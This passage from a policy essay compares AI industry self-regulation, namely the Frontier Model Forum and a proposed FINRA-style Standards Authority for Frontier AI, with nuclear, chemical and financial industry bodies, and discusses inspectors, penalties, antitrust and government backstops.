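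| Penalties | Higher premiums, peer pressure, referral to the NRC | Expulsion, never used | Fines and expulsion, seldom used against large dealers | None within the industry |
| What outsiders could see | Little, but the NRC could read the reports | Emissions, but no outside check on compliance | Price quotations | Mostly what developers choose to publish |

### The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

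AI developers set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. All its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about risks, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum says the agreement covers threats, dangerous abilities that members discover, and weaknesses such as ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The arrangement is voluntary and resembles the warnings that INPO circulates among plants, but the Forum does not send inspectors or grade its members. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argued that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them serve different purposes, and that one mechanism should not try to do all three.

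AI companies have cooperated most easily against outsiders. *Frontier Model Forum*, a post relaying a Bloomberg report, says that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that train models on their models' output. Each company loses money to such copying and gives up little by helping the others stop it, so this cooperation is weak evidence of whether one of them would report another for releasing a dangerous model.

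The same three companies now want to go further and create a standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modeled on FINRA. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they intend to proceed without it and hope to launch by early 2027.

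FINRA, the NASD's successor, is an odd model for a body with no government oversight because it works under the SEC's supervision, as Hadfield and Freedman (2026) point out in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. They think private bodies do well at technical coordination, as when American railways agreed on time zones. A railway that ignored the agreed time would mainly have inconvenienced itself. The internet and mobile standards that Mueller and Yoo admire are similar, because a company whose products don't connect to anyone else's will lose customers. But a developer that quietly skips a safety test saves time and money, so somebody has to enforce safety standards.

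### What AI developers would have to change

AI developers share some of the nuclear companies' fear. The Straits Times links their plan to growing public alarm about AI, and a catastrophe at one company would probably bring new restrictions on all of them. But AI has not had an accident like Three Mile Island, and the chemical industry's experience after Bhopal suggests that even a terrible accident may produce only a weak code.

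Rivalry between AI developers would make it difficult to copy INPO's inspections. Most of INPO's inspectors came from other power companies, which spread good practice because those companies had few valuable secrets to protect. Google would be very unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers spend two weeks examining an unreleased model. Anthropic would not let competitors read most of the key evidence in METR's assessment. INPO also removed a plant's name from any lesson it shared with the industry, but there are so few frontier AI developers that the others could often guess which one had made the mistake.

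An AI authority would therefore need its own permanent inspectors, paid enough that they would turn down jobs at the companies they inspect. INPO matches industry salaries, which a government agency usually cannot do. Matching AI developers' salaries would be expensive, but the total would be very small compared with the largest developers' revenue.

Penalties would be harder to arrange. Expulsion from the authority would do little harm to a developer unless customers, insurers or governments insisted on membership, and no insurer yet does for AI what the nuclear mutual does for INPO. Antitrust law also limits how severely competitors can punish one another, as King and Lenox note of the chemical association. The boiler and conduit cases show how easily a group of companies could use such powers against a newcomer.

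Government could fill several of these gaps. For instance, the FRONTIER Act's emergency suspensions resemble the order that closed Peach Bottom, so an industry authority that found an imminent danger could report it to officials with the power to act. The law would need to require the authority to report such dangers and to let officials read its reports, even if the public could not. The NASD's history suggests that people from outside the industry would also need to hold a majority on the authority's board, and that outside researchers would need enough data to notice what the authority overlooks.

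A private authority could also make such a law less likely. Hadfield and Freedman warn that self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules, and the oil spill commission describes a case where this seems to have happened. Electric utilities that had opposed regulation of toxic coal ash adopted a voluntary plan for handling it, and the Environmental Protection Agency refrained from regulating it. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee collapsed, releasing more than a billion gallons of the ash into nearby land and rivers.
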